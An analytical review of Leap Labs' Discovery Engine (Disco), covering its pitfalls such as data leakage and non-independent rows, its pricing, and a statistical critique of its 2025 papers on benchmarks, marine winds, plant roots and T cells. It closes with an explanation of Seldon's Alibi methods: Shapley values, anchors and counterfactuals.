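Leakage occurs when a column reveals the value the model is supposed to predict. Leap Labs uses the example of a medical table in which the target is a diagnosis code and another column contains the same diagnosis in words. A model will predict the code almost perfectly from the words, and the pattern will hold just as well in the held-out rows.

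The column may instead restate the target in a less obvious way. Leap's main example comes from FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported harms from medicines. The target might be whether a case was serious, and the table may also record whether the patient died or went to hospital, which are among the criteria for calling a case serious. The software would then report that death predicts seriousness. Similarly, revenue and cost determine profit, and the answers to individual questions make up an overall survey score. Such patterns tend to have the smallest p-values in the report because they are true by definition.

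Leap tells customers to exclude these columns before a run and calls this the most important step for getting meaningful results. It also advises removing row numbers, patient identifiers and columns calculated from others, such as body mass index when height and weight are present. The customer, or an agent acting for them, has to do this by hand. Someone who understands the subject must first choose the target and decide which columns are legitimate evidence about it, even though Leap advertises a search "without biases or assumptions".

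Rows that are not independent of each other cause a less visible problem. If the 5,012 rows came from 50 farms and the software divided them at random, most farms would appear in both the training and held-out rows. The test would show that the pattern recurs on those farms, but not whether it would hold on others. Disco's Python package accepts a setting called "timeseries_groups", which suggests Leap has considered related cases, but the package page doesn't explain what the setting does.

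### Running Disco and paying for it

Users can upload a file of up to 5 gigabytes through Disco's website, and programmers can install the Python package and start a run with a few lines of code. AI agents connect through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking them to outside software, and can ask for a price before starting a run. A sample log on PyPI shows a run finishing in just under eight minutes.

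Leap instructs agents to go through the columns with the user and then run Disco before doing anything else. It also tells them not to write their own code to analyse the data. An agent that followed these instructions strictly would not check for duplicated patients or rows from the same farm, which a few simple calculations might reveal.

Public runs are free, but Leap publishes the data. In these runs the software searches only to depth two and always uses language models. In a private run, the customer can choose the depth, up to two less than the number of columns. The Python package defaults to public runs and the sample code doesn't change that, so anyone who runs the code on a confidential table will make the table public.

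The language models are off by default in private runs. According to PyPI, the software then doesn't assess novelty and marks every pattern "confirmatory". A customer who sets the sample code to run privately and changes nothing else will get an empty list of novel patterns, whatever the data contains.

Leap changed its prices in 2026. The figure of $21 for a 10.5-megabyte file at depth two is based on the old price of $1 a credit, which still appears in a directory's copy of an older Leap readme, the introductory file that accompanies the software. Leap's own package page and its instructions for agents, both from May 2026, list $0.10 a credit. This is almost certainly the current price, because the older readme also uses a name for the depth setting that Leap has since replaced. The same file, with 25 columns, now takes 55 credits and costs $5.50.

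Leap Labs says the monthly plans still cost $49 and $199 but now include 500 and 2,000 credits. A later copy of the readme combines the new price per credit with the old allowances of 50 and 200. Those allowances must be leftovers, since subscribers would otherwise pay about ten times as much per credit as everyone else.

Leap sells credits in packs of 100 for $10, and a free account receives 10 credits a month. A new customer who buys one pack has 110 credits, exactly enough for two runs of the size in the example. The $49 plan covers nine such runs a month and the $199 plan covers 36. Credits cost almost as much through the plans as in packs, although the $199 plan allows five users.

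The $5.50 probably doesn't include the comparison with published research, because the sample estimate has the language models switched off and Leap says they cost extra. Leap doesn't publish the surcharge, but customers can get an estimate before they commit to a run. Leap may also hide some patterns from free accounts, including novel ones, and it instructs agents to tell users how many more they could see by upgrading.

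## How strong is the evidence that the Discovery Engine finds anything new?

In 2025 Leap employees and their collaborators released four papers on the Discovery Engine's findings. One benchmarked it on five existing datasets, and the other three studied sea winds, plant roots and immune cells. The papers show that the software can build accurate models and recover relationships that specialists already knew. The evidence that it finds anything new is much weaker. The best candidate is an effect of manganese on the layout of plant roots, but so far only one dataset supports it. None of the three studies appears to have come out in a journal since.

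### A benchmark on five published datasets

Foxabbott and colleagues chose five recent papers in which scientists had applied machine learning to a table of data. They ran the Discovery Engine on the same data, matched its set-up to each paper's design, and compared its predictions with those of the paper's best model. They estimate that the original analyses took weeks or months, while theirs took a few hours.

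The main results are below. Accuracy is the share of cases a model classifies correctly. R² is the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

| Dataset | Measure | Original paper | Discovery Engine | Engine's best model |
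|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 91.5% | 97.7% | Gradient-boosted trees |
| Concrete strength | Prediction error | 3.26 | 0.28 | Neural network |
| Climate beliefs | Average R², four outcomes | 0.468 | 0.485 | Random forest |
| Ozone | Average R², 15 measures | 0.535 | 0.653 | Neural network |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 89.1% | 89.3% | Random forest |

The engine did better on all five, but worse on several of the results behind these figures. In the climate study, it did slightly worse on two of the four outcomes (support for climate policy and willingness to share climate information online). It also did worse on one of the 15 ozone measures. For hepatitis and hearing loss, its accuracy was higher but its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one, was lower. AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.977 for hepatitis and from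 0.947 to 0.895 for hearing loss. A clinic ranking patients by risk might therefore prefer the original models.

Some of the improvements are too small to mean much. The hearing data cover 2,814 people, so if a fifth of them were in the test set, a gain of 0.2 percentage points amounts to about one person. Foxabbott and colleagues give a single score for each target, with no margin of error, so readers can't tell which small differences would remain if the data were split differently.

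The climate average also mixes two different measures. The original researchers reported 74% classification accuracy for the sharing outcome, but Leap listed this as an R² of 0.74 in its table and averaged it with three real R² values.

Ozone is the engine's most convincing result because the engine won on 14 measures, usually by a clear margin. But more than a quarter of the average gain comes from one measure, a count of days with very high ozone, on which R² rose from 0.12 to 0.61. On a similar count with a lower threshold, the engine lost, 0.24 to 0.32. Few monitoring stations record many such days, so these two scores may depend heavily on which stations ended up in the test set. The original ozone models were also easier to beat than the others, because the scientists who built them meant them as a starting point for others to improve on.

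Tree-based models performed best on three of the five datasets, yet in its entry to the start-up contest at The AI Conference, Leap credits its results to "deep learning's superhuman pattern recognition". On hepatitis, climate beliefs and hearing loss, the engine's best model was the same broad type as the original paper's, so any improvement must have come from something more ordinary, such as better settings or cleaner data. The software sensibly tries several kinds of model and keeps the best, but a scientist could do the same with free tools, and the benchmark doesn't compare the engine with any of them.

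### The concrete result

Leap's largest improvement is also the hardest to accept. The original model predicted the compressive strength of concrete, the pressure at which it fails, with a root-mean-square error of 3.26 megapascals. This measure of average error gives extra weight to large mistakes. Foxabbott and colleagues report an error of 0.28 and call it an order-of-magnitude improvement. They don't state the unit, and they don't report R², which doesn't depend on the unit.

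An error of 0.28 MPa would be extraordinarily low. Samples from one batch of concrete typically differ in strength by more than that when a laboratory crushes them, and a model given only the recipe and the age can't predict those differences.

A change of scale could explain the figure. Before training a model, software often subtracts the average from each numerical column and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If Leap's software did this to the target and never converted the errors back, then

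Error in MPa = 0.28 × (standard deviation of strength in MPa)

Leap's error would equal the original 3.26 MPa if the strengths had a standard deviation of 11.6 MPa. If the standard deviation is higher, Leap's model was worse than the one Leap claims to have beaten. At 16 MPa, for example, its error would be about 4.5 MPa. This dataset could easily have a spread of that size because it includes concrete of different ages. On the same reading, R² would be about 0.92, which is good but unremarkable.

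The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Leap also reports the average size of the errors, which fell by a factor of 11, from 2.35 to 0.21. The other measure fell by a similar factor, 12. A change of unit would shrink both equally, but a real improvement could too. In Leap's wind study, the error on a numerical target appears to be in the original units, so the software doesn't always report scaled errors. Leap could settle the question by reporting one R² value.

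The network's accuracy matters for the findings as well as the score. The original researchers had ranked age, the ratio of water to cement, slag content and water as the strongest influences on the concrete's strength. The engine's top three were the ratio of aggregate (sand and gravel) to cement, the ratio of coarse to fine aggregate, and slag. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that the difference is unsurprising because their network was more accurate and had learned patterns that the older model missed. If the network was in fact less accurate, that argument fails, and Leap would have to explain why age is missing from the top three even though concrete keeps hardening long after it sets.

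### The patterns in the benchmark

A model can predict better by making finer use of known relationships, so the patterns are more direct evidence of discovery than the prediction scores. Leap says the engine returned many patterns for each dataset, but the company shows only one for each, or two for hearing loss, so readers see only the patterns it picked.

Most of these patterns are familiar, and Foxabbott and colleagues acknowledge this. They say the concrete pattern agrees with established principles, and they use existing research to explain why ozone is high in warm, polluted places. The hearing patterns link better hearing in middle age to low lead in the blood and high vitamin E intake, links the original researchers had already reported. Recovering known facts is a useful check on the software, but it doesn't show that the software can find new ones.

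The climate pattern is less familiar. Belief in climate change was especially low among people who distrust science and live in countries that score high on a climate-risk index. Leap cites similar findings from Canada and Australia and suggests a wider trend. The survey had 4,635 participants but covered only 55 countries, so the top tenth of the index contains about six countries. Those countries may share a religion, a language or a level of income that explains the result, and interviewing more people in each wouldn't rule that out.

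Leap's clearest claim to novelty is a pattern in hepatitis C involving AST and ALP, two enzymes that doctors measure in blood to check the liver. People whose AST was in the top fifth of the sample and whose ALP was between 50 and 66 units per litre were very likely to be infected. ALP in that range was, on its own, associated with a lower risk. Earlier research had linked ALP to hepatitis C only at levels above 120, so Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that the two enzymes may interact in a way nobody had noticed.

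Their significance test doesn't address this suggestion, because it compares people who meet the conditions with the whole sample. Suppose 60 of 600 people are infected, and 48 of those 60 are among the 120 people with high AST. The infection rate is 10% overall and 40% among people with high AST. Even if ALP made no difference, a group of 30 people with high AST and ALP in the chosen range would include about 12 infected people. Comparing that group with the overall rate of 10% gives a p-value far below one in a million. The test should compare people with high AST whose ALP is inside the range with those whose ALP is outside it.

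Even if that comparison supported the pattern, someone would need to repeat it on other patients, because the software found the 50-to-66 range by searching these patients' data. Hospitals routinely record both enzymes, so the check would be cheap.

### Wind over the sea

In the wind study, *Explaining Surface Layer Theory Departures in Marine Flux Profiles with Data-Driven Discovery*, Foxabbott, Mckee-Reid and colleagues (2025) used the engine to study where a standard theory of the air near the Earth's surface breaks down at sea. The paper's authors included two outside specialists from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

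Monin–Obukhov similarity theory dates from the 1950s, and weather and climate models use it to estimate how much heat and momentum pass between the air and the surface below. In the simplest case, in which heating and cooling don't affect the turbulence, it gives the wind speed *u* at height *z* as

*u*(*z*) = (*f* ÷ 0.4) × ln(*z* ÷ *r*)

where *r* describes the roughness of the surface and *f*, the friction velocity, describes how strongly the wind drags on it. The logarithm grows with height, so the wind should always be faster higher up. The theory also assumes that the flow of heat is roughly the same at every height within this lowest layer of air.

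Foxabbott and colleagues tested both predictions with readings taken from buoys off California and Florida between 2021 and 2023. The buoys measured wind and heat flow at about 3 and 5 metres above the water and averaged the results over ten minutes. In 19.8% of the 81,036 readings, the wind was slower higher up.

The engine trained 103 models to predict when this would happen and another 103 to predict how sharply the heat flow changed with height. Gradient boosting performed best both times. The best wind model had an AUC of 1.0 on its training readings and 0.80 on the test readings. It had therefore learned to separate the training readings perfectly, including their accidental features, and had a real but moderate ability to predict others. The 0.80 may overstate that ability. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose the test readings, and if they chose them at random, most would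 come from the same buoy as a training reading taken ten minutes earlier or later, in almost the same weather.

Patterns from a model that has memorised its training data need a strict test on new data. Foxabbott and colleagues validated their patterns against the full dataset, which includes the readings the model had memorised. Leap now describes a hold-out test for Disco, which should be stricter.

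### Known mechanisms and hand-made columns

The engine reported about 20 discoveries for each target, and the researchers linked the most interesting ones to three physical mechanisms. Near the coast, air arriving from the land adjusts to a smoother and often cooler surface, which produces distinct layers close to the water. Far from shore, when the wind is weak, long waves can travel faster than the wind and push the air just above them, creating a low jet with slower air on top. Also far from shore, warm, moist air over cold water forms a stable layer that suppresses mixing, so the flow of heat varies sharply with height.

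All three mechanisms appear in the paper's own review of earlier research. Foxabbott and colleagues write that the engine "surfaced evidence for existing hypotheses". In its contest entry, Leap described the same work as "strong evidence disproving a foundational assumption of the field". Meteorologists already knew that the assumption often fails at sea. The theory's weaknesses there were one reason for the buoy project, which aimed to develop a replacement. The study adds an estimate of how often the theory fails in these waters and under what conditions. It also suggests that forecasting software could flag situations such as wind blowing from the land near a coast.

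The researchers contributed more to the discoveries than Leap's description of a search "without prior hypotheses" suggests. Before running the engine, they added columns for whether the wind came from the land, how far the buoy was from the coast, how fast the waves moved relative to the wind, and how much warmer the air was than the sea. The three mechanisms correspond closely to those columns. The researchers also chose to analyse readings near the shore separately from those farther out. These were sensible decisions that relied on knowledge of the subject, and a customer without that knowledge might upload only the raw measurements and get much less back.

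The evidence for the wave mechanism is weaker than it looks. The engine's pattern combines weak wind with a high "wave age", which is wave speed divided by wind speed. Weak wind raises this ratio, so the two conditions partly overlap. Weak wind also makes measurement error more important. With a friction velocity of 0.2 metres per second, the formula predicts that the wind at 5 metres is about 0.26 metres per second faster than at 3 metres, and the expected gap is much smaller in very light wind. A slight mismatch between the two sensors could make the upper wind look slower than the lower wind. Foxabbott and colleagues argue that noise alone can't explain their results because the anomalies follow a consistent physical pattern, but noise that mattered most in light wind would also produce a pattern.

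### Odds ratios and tiny p-values

The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. Foxabbott and colleagues report an "odds ratio" of 1.60 for readings within 3 kilometres of land, comparing wind from the land with wind from the sea. They obtained it by dividing one proportion by the other, 0.268 by 0.168. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the correct calculation is

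(0.268 ÷ 0.732) ÷ (0.168 ÷ 0.832) = 1.81

The table gives the share of readings in which wind speed fell with height, along with both ratios.

| Distance from land | Wind from sea | Wind from land | Ratio of proportions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 km | 16.8% | 26.8% | 1.60 | 1.81 |
| 3–6 km | 13.8% | 21.9% | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| 6–12 km | 15.0% | 22.5% | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Over 12 km | 33.2% | 27.0% | 0.81 | 0.74 |

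The paper also makes the opposite mistake. It calculates an odds ratio of 2.54 for how often the two anomalies occur together, then describes this as "2.54 times more likely", when the ratio of proportions is 2.40. Neither mistake changes the direction of a result.

A larger discrepancy concerns where the theory fails most. The paper's abstract says that both anomalies were most common near the shore with wind from the land. Its tables show that the wind anomaly was most common more than 12 kilometres out, with wind from the sea. Sharp changes in heat flow were also most common beyond 12 kilometres, at 8.6% of readings when the wind came from the land, compared with 6.0% within 3 kilometres. The data do show an effect of wind direction near the coast.

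The paper gives a p-value of 6.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ for the difference in the first row of the table. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test assumes that every reading is independent. If a breeze blows from the land for six hours, one buoy records it 36 times, and nearby buoys record it too. The 81,036 readings add up to only 563 days of measurement by a single buoy, and several buoys were often running on the same day.

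The p-value depends heavily on how many of the readings are independent, as a rough calculation shows. The reported p-value corresponds to a difference about 24 times its standard error, the amount of variation expected from chance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. If 36 consecutive readings carry only as much information as one independent reading, the true standard error is six times larger, so the difference is four standard errors and the p-value is about 0.00003. If a whole day's 144 readings count as one, the difference is two standard errors and the p-value is about 0.02. For buoys between 6 and 12 kilometres out, counting each day as one reading raises the p-value from 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ to about 0.24, which is too high to be evidence of a difference.

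The coastal effect is probably real, because physics predicts it and it appears in three of the four distance bands. But Leap's software ranks patterns partly by statistical strength, and p-values greatly overstate that strength in data like these, as they would in repeated measurements of a patient or a machine. A better test would leave out whole days, or a whole deployment of buoys, and check whether the pattern recurred in the omitted data.

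### Plant roots

Leap's contest entry lists a finding about plant roots as its other new discovery. Biologists at the Salk Institute in California and IPSiM, a plant-science institute in Montpellier, led the research, and four Leap employees contributed. Faizi, Mehta and colleagues, in *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization*, a preprint from July 2025, studied how the roots of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, balance two aims. Short, direct routes carry water and nutrients efficiently, but giving every root tip its own direct route takes more material. The researchers describe the balance with a number *α* between 0 and 1. The ideal layout for a given *α* is the one that minimises

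*α* × (total length of root) + (1 − *α*) × (travel distance)

where travel distance is the sum of the distances along the roots from the base of the stem to each tip. At *α* = 0 only travel distance matters, and at *α* = 1 only the amount of material does. The researchers measured a plant's *α* by finding which ideal layout its roots most resembled. *Arabidopsis* scored close to 0, so it strongly favours efficient transport.

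To find out what shifts this balance, researchers grew more than 10,000 plants with 27 combinations of nutrients and mutations and recorded 18 traits over time. Averaging similar plants reduced about 180,000 measurements to about 12,000. The engine trained a small neural network on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest.

Faizi and colleagues describe what happens next in more detail than Leap's own papers do. The engine ranks the inputs by importance and finds the training examples that best represent a high or low prediction. It also generates artificial examples that push the model's output as high or as low as possible, and looks for the smallest changes that would switch a prediction. The artificial examples follow the same idea as the class prototypes in Leap's first product, but they are rows of numbers instead of pictures. Faizi and colleagues don't explain how the software turns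 such examples into ranges and conditions. They also say that language models help group and rank the results before the final validation, whereas Leap's benchmark paper, from the same month, says that language models are used only after it.

The researchers first tried the engine on total root length, which biologists understand well. It correctly found that roots lengthen with age, that plants moved to low nitrogen grow longer roots in search of it, and that plants with a particular pair of mutations have short roots. It also placed the greatest length at day 20, although the experiment ran to day 21 and roots keep growing. Faizi and colleagues attributed this to the small number of measurements from the last days. A customer who didn't know that roots keep growing could have mistaken the day-20 peak for a real biological effect.

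For *α*, the engine identified age, the same pair of mutations and, among the nutrients, manganese. Plants that spent five days without manganese and then moved to a high dose had unusually low values of *α*. The researchers found the same effect when they checked the original measurements, and across eight manganese treatments, *α* fell as manganese rose. No other nutrient they tested had this effect, and neither did iron, which is chemically similar.

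The manganese result is the strongest evidence that the engine has pointed scientists to something they didn't know. The biologists had included manganese in the experiment, but they credit the engine with picking it out and say the result guided their next experiment. However, all the supporting comparisons seem to use the same plants in which the engine found the effect. Growing a new batch at several manganese levels would be a much better test.

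The follow-up experiment addressed a different question, and the result was negative. Faizi and colleagues grew plants that lacked one of two proteins, NRAMP1 and IRT1, that carry manganese into the root. Plants without NRAMP1 are known to contain less manganese, so if the amount inside the root controlled its layout, their *α* should have differed from that of normal plants. Neither mutant differed, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that manganese outside the plant matters but that these two proteins don't mediate its effect. Other proteins may compensate for the missing ones, roots may sense manganese in the soil directly, or the original finding could be weaker than it appears. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

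Leap's contest entry claims much more than the preprint does. It reports a "novel combination of genotype and nutrient profile that dramatically improves root structures" and links it to crop yields. The preprint discusses the mutations and manganese as separate influences, and it doesn't treat a lower *α* as an improvement, since the plant gains shorter routes by using more material. The mutant the engine singled out for its low *α* also had the shortest roots in the data. *Arabidopsis* is not a crop, and the researchers didn't measure yield.

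### T cells

The last study concerns T cells, immune cells that recognise infected or cancerous cells through receptors on their surface. In *Automated Discovery of Patterns in T-Cell Receptor Physicochemical Signatures*, Shams, Bishop and colleagues used the engine on published receptors from cancer patients, only some of which react to tumours. The engine found combinations of properties, such as electrical charge and the length of the part that touches the target, that predict which receptors react. More than half of the patterns involved both of the receptor's two chains.

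A reliable version of this would let laboratories screen receptors on a computer before testing them. But Shams and colleagues say the patterns could inform receptor design, so the practical benefit has not yet been shown. Because receptors from one patient can resemble each other, the most important test would be whether the patterns predict reactions in patients outside the original data. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

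### Agents that show their work

Other groups automate the search for findings with AI agents that write and run their own analysis code. Examples are Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, and AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Kosmos links the statements in its reports to the code or publications behind them. AutoDiscovery proposes hypotheses, tests them on a dataset and favours results that differ from a language model's predictions.

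The main advantage of this approach is that scientists can read the code behind a claim and notice, for example, that a test treats ten-minute readings as independent. Disco customers can check a finished pattern against the data, but they can't see how the software arrived at it or which alternatives it rejected.

Leap reasonably objects to such agents, arguing in its contest entry that language models learn from a flawed scientific literature and will "inherit and amplify" its problems. An agent may look only where published research points, while a search that starts from the data could find a relationship nobody would have proposed. The manganese result gives this argument some support. The benchmark doesn't test the argument, because it compares the engine with models that scientists built by hand, not with agents working on the same tables.

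### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns in a real dataset. If the engine reports ten patterns in a table of crop yields, scientists can check those ten, but they can't count the ones it missed. They can with simulated data, because a researcher writes the rules that generate the table, hides them from the software, and counts how many it recovers. A reader of Leap's 2025 blog post on AI and science recommended that the company start with simulated data, but Leap's published benchmark uses only real datasets.

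*Searching for What Matters* (2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, describes a large test of this kind. The test uses 15 simulated datasets of one to ten million rows each, based on the columns of real tables about subjects such as health and finance. The researchers planted 351 mechanisms in them. Some are simple thresholds, while others apply only to one group of people or reverse direction depending on another variable. The datasets also contain decoys, which are columns that are correlated with a real cause but have no effect of their own.

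The software under test receives a table and the name of the outcome, much as Disco does, and must generate hypotheses. The evaluator checks each one by intervening in the simulation. Suppose one hypothesis is that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator sets the time since purchase to values on either side of 47 days, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares how many simulated customers leave. The direction and conditions of the hypothesis must be correct, and the size of the effect must be correct to within 10%.

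This test is harder than the one Disco applies to its own patterns. If humid fields yield more only because they have richer soil, a pattern linking humidity to yield will pass Disco's test on held-out rows but fail when the evaluator raises the humidity of a simulated field and the yield stays the same.

The researchers' own agent, HypAgent, uses a language model to propose directions and tests them with code. After accepting a hypothesis, it removes the variation that the hypothesis explains, so that strong effects no longer hide weak ones. The interventions supported 47% of its proposals, and it recovered 51% of the planted mechanisms. Its combined score was 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the best existing method. In most of its failures, it had noticed a relevant variable but got the shape of the relationship or the conditions wrong. Leap's benchmark largely doesn't test for this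 kind of error, because it counts the engine as agreeing with earlier research when both rank the same columns as important.

These scores don't show how Leap's software would do on this test. The test may favour agents built on language models, because a language model proposed the planted mechanisms and another might guess some of them from the column names. Disco describes groups of rows and doesn't claim to predict what an intervention would do, so a fair test would score it separately on whether it found the right columns and ranges.

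Anyone could run a small version of that test. A researcher could simulate 5,000 fields with 25 columns, make yield depend on three planted combinations of conditions, add a few decoys, and submit the table to Disco. Repeating this with weaker effects and fewer rows would show when the software begins to miss the planted combinations. Running an ordinary subgroup-discovery program on the same tables would show how much Leap's models and secret extraction method add. Public runs are free, and letting Leap publish the data would do no harm because it would be invented.

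## How do Seldon's Alibi libraries explain a prediction?

Seldon released its Python library, Alibi Explain, in May 2019 because no standard library brought together the explanation methods that researchers were publishing. Klaise and colleagues listed eight methods in 2021, and Seldon's *Algorithm Overview* now lists 13. Other researchers invented most of them, but Seldon's staff devised two, both for generating counterfactuals. Alibi computes Shapley values by running the free SHAP library.

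Seldon's main contribution is a shared interface for these methods. A programmer creates an "explainer" by supplying the model, or just a function that returns its predictions. The programmer fits the explainer to training data if the method needs it, then requests an explanation for a row of data. Each explanation includes the settings that produced it, which Klaise and colleagues intended as an audit trail.

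A second library, Alibi Detect, looks for outliers, drift and inputs designed to fool a model, according to PyPI's *Algorithms for monitoring and explaining machine learning models*. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. For example, a credit model may become less accurate if interest rates rise and applicants carry more debt than the borrowers in its training data did. Alibi Detect can warn the lender about the change, but it doesn't explain why the model refused an applicant.

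A refused loan can have several explanations, depending on what someone wants to know.

| What someone wants to know | Method | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| How much did each input raise or lower the score? | Shapley values | Predictions only, with a faster version that reads decision trees |
| Which facts were enough to settle the decision? | Anchors | Predictions only |
| What small change would have led to approval? | Counterfactuals | Predictions only, or gradients |
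| How much did each input add on the way from a neutral case to this one? | Integrated gradients | Gradients |

Suppose the lender's model scores every applicant between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.50. The average applicant scores 0.50, and the applicant who earns £180,000 a year and has recent debt collection accounts scores 0.45.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature attribution from game theory, where it divides a payout among players according to their contributions. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is this applicant's score minus the average, which is −0.05. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only two inputs, income and debts, and scores the applicant as follows.

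| Known inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.70 |
| Debts only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.45 |

The effect of income depends on whether it is added before or after the debts. Adding it first raises the score by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70. Adding it second raises the score by only 0.05, from 0.40 to 0.45. The Shapley value of income is the average of the two, +0.125. Debts lower the score by 0.10 if added first and by 0.25 if added second, so their Shapley value is −0.175. The two values add up to −0.05, the total change in the score from 0.50 to 0.45.

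For a model with *M* inputs, the value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = (1 ÷ *M*) × the sum, over every set *S* of the other inputs, of [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)] ÷ *C*(*M* − 1, |*S*|)

where *f*(*S*) is the score when the model knows only the inputs in *S*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *C*(*M* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the effect of input *i* over all sets of the same size and then over all sizes. Inputs with identical effects get equal values, and an input that never changes the score gets zero.

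This is easy with two inputs, but 25 inputs form about 33.6 million sets. Most models also can't score a row with missing entries. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, handles both problems by approximation, as Seldon's *KernelSHAP* describes. It fills each missing entry with values from a sample of past applicants, called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. In the example, "income only" means this applicant's income combined with other people's debts.

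Kernel SHAP then scores a sample of the sets, by default 2*M* + 2,048 of them, or 2,098 for 25 inputs. It looks for the values *φ* that minimise

sum over the sampled sets *S* of *π*(*S*) × [*f*(*S*) − (sum of *φ*ⱼ for the inputs *j* in *S*)]²

with *f*(*S*) now measured from the average score. This is an ordinary weighted regression, in which the weight of a set is

*π*(*S*) = (*M* − 1) ÷ [*C*(*M*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*M* − |*S*|)]

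The weights favour very small and very large sets, because an input's effect is clearest when it is added on its own or removed from a nearly complete row. With 25 inputs, the 25 single-input sets together get 6.5 times as much weight as the 5.2 million sets of 12 inputs. In the two-input example, the regression gives exactly +0.125 and −0.175 if the values must add up to −0.05.

Even the approximation takes a lot of computation. If Kernel SHAP fills in each of the 2,098 sets from 300 background rows, explaining one refusal takes about 630,000 predictions. Seldon's software warns users who supply more than 300 rows, and Seldon recommends faster, more accurate methods for the types of model that have them.

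Tree SHAP is the usual choice for models built from decision trees. When an input is missing, one version follows both branches of any test on that input and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. It handles all sets of missing inputs at once, so its running time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of doubling with every extra input. For trees six tests deep and 25 inputs, that factor is 36 rather than 33.6 million. Another version uses background rows, which is slower but doesn't approximate the effect of a missing input.

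Correlated inputs can make Shapley values misleading. People with high incomes usually have high credit limits, but Kernel SHAP may combine this applicant's £180,000 income with a student's £500 credit limit. The training data probably contained no such customer, so the model's score for one could be almost anything, yet Kernel SHAP uses that score to calculate the explanation.

The values also depend on the background data. An income of £180,000 raises the score a lot compared with all applicants. If the lender used only other high earners as the background, the value for income would be close to zero for the same model and applicant. Seldon recommends trying several backgrounds before using the explanations, and checking how much the values vary with sample size, since two runs of Kernel SHAP could rank an applicant's reasons differently.

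Shapley values are also easy to mistake for advice. The value for debts is −0.175, so the applicant might expect a typical debt record to add 0.175 to the score. In the example it would add 0.25, because the model gives this income a score of 0.70 when combined with other people's debts. The value of −0.175 averages this effect with the smaller effect of debts when income is unknown, but this applicant's income is known.

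### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule whose conditions, when met, almost always lead the model to make the same prediction. For this applicant it might be "if there are debt collection accounts from the past 24 months and at least four recent credit applications, refuse". Seldon's *Anchors* defines a rule's precision as the probability that the model makes the same decision about other applicants who meet its conditions, and its coverage as the share of all applicants who meet them.

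To estimate precision, Alibi creates artificial applicants. It keeps the original applicant's values for the columns in the rule, or stays within the same band if a column is numerical, and fills the other columns with values from training rows. The search for a rule starts with no conditions and adds one at a time until precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 by default. An invented search might go like this.

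| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Debt collection accounts | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Debt collection accounts and at least four recent credit applications | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Without any conditions, the precision is the share of applicants the model refuses. The last rule passes, so the search stops. If several rules pass, Alibi returns the one with the widest coverage.

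Testing every possible rule would take far too long, so Alibi keeps only the most promising few after each round. With 25 columns, it first compares 25 rules with one condition each. If it keeps the best five, it then compares up to 120 rules with two conditions. It uses most of its predictions on rules whose precision is hard to tell apart. The amount of computation still grows roughly with the square of the number of columns, and is highest for applicants close to the border between approval and refusal.

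Those applicants also tend to get the least useful rules. This applicant scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.50, so a small change elsewhere in the application could reverse the decision. The rule may need many conditions to prevent that. In a real example from Seldon, a rule for a model that grades wine has four conditions and covers only 3% of wines. A rule that long is also harder to understand.

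Unbalanced data cause a related problem. If a lender approves 97% of applicants, the anchor for an approval may have no conditions, because almost anyone would have been approved. The anchor for a refusal may be very long, because most of the values Alibi draws for columns not in the anchor come from people the model would approve. Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats both results as expected behaviour. When no anchor reaches the required precision, Alibi returns one that falls short, so users need to check the reported precision.

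An anchor gives conditions that are enough for a refusal but may not be necessary for one. If the applicant cleared the debt collection accounts, the model might still refuse the loan for another reason. Precision also depends on artificial applicants, so correlated columns can distort it in the same way they distort Shapley values.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the model's output. It is often what a refused applicant wants most, for example "with one debt collection account instead of three, you would have been approved". The basic method in Alibi starts with the applicant's row *x* and looks for a new row *x*′ that minimises

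Loss = (*f*(*x*′) − *p*)² + *λ* × distance(*x*′, *x*)

where *p* is the score to aim for. The distance is the total of the changes across all columns, and *λ* sets how heavily it counts. Suppose the aim is 0.60. One candidate changes the row by 0.5 units and scores 0.48, and another changes it by 1.5 units and scores 0.60. With *λ* at 0.02, their losses are 0.0244 and 0.03, so the first candidate wins even though the lender would still refuse it. With *λ* at 0.01, the losses are 0.0194 and 0.015, and the second wins.

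Alibi searches for *x*′ by gradient descent, adjusting the columns step by step to reduce the loss. If it can't read the gradients from the model, it estimates them by running the model many more times. Neither approach works for decision trees, whose score stays flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps. This seriously limits its use for lenders, because tree-based models are popular for tabular data. Alibi's older counterfactual methods also depend on code for TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of Google's machine-learning software, and can't run in the same session as its newer ones.

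The row closest to the applicant's may also describe someone who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment. To avoid this, two of the older methods use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on real rows, so it reconstructs implausible ones badly, and the search can penalise them.

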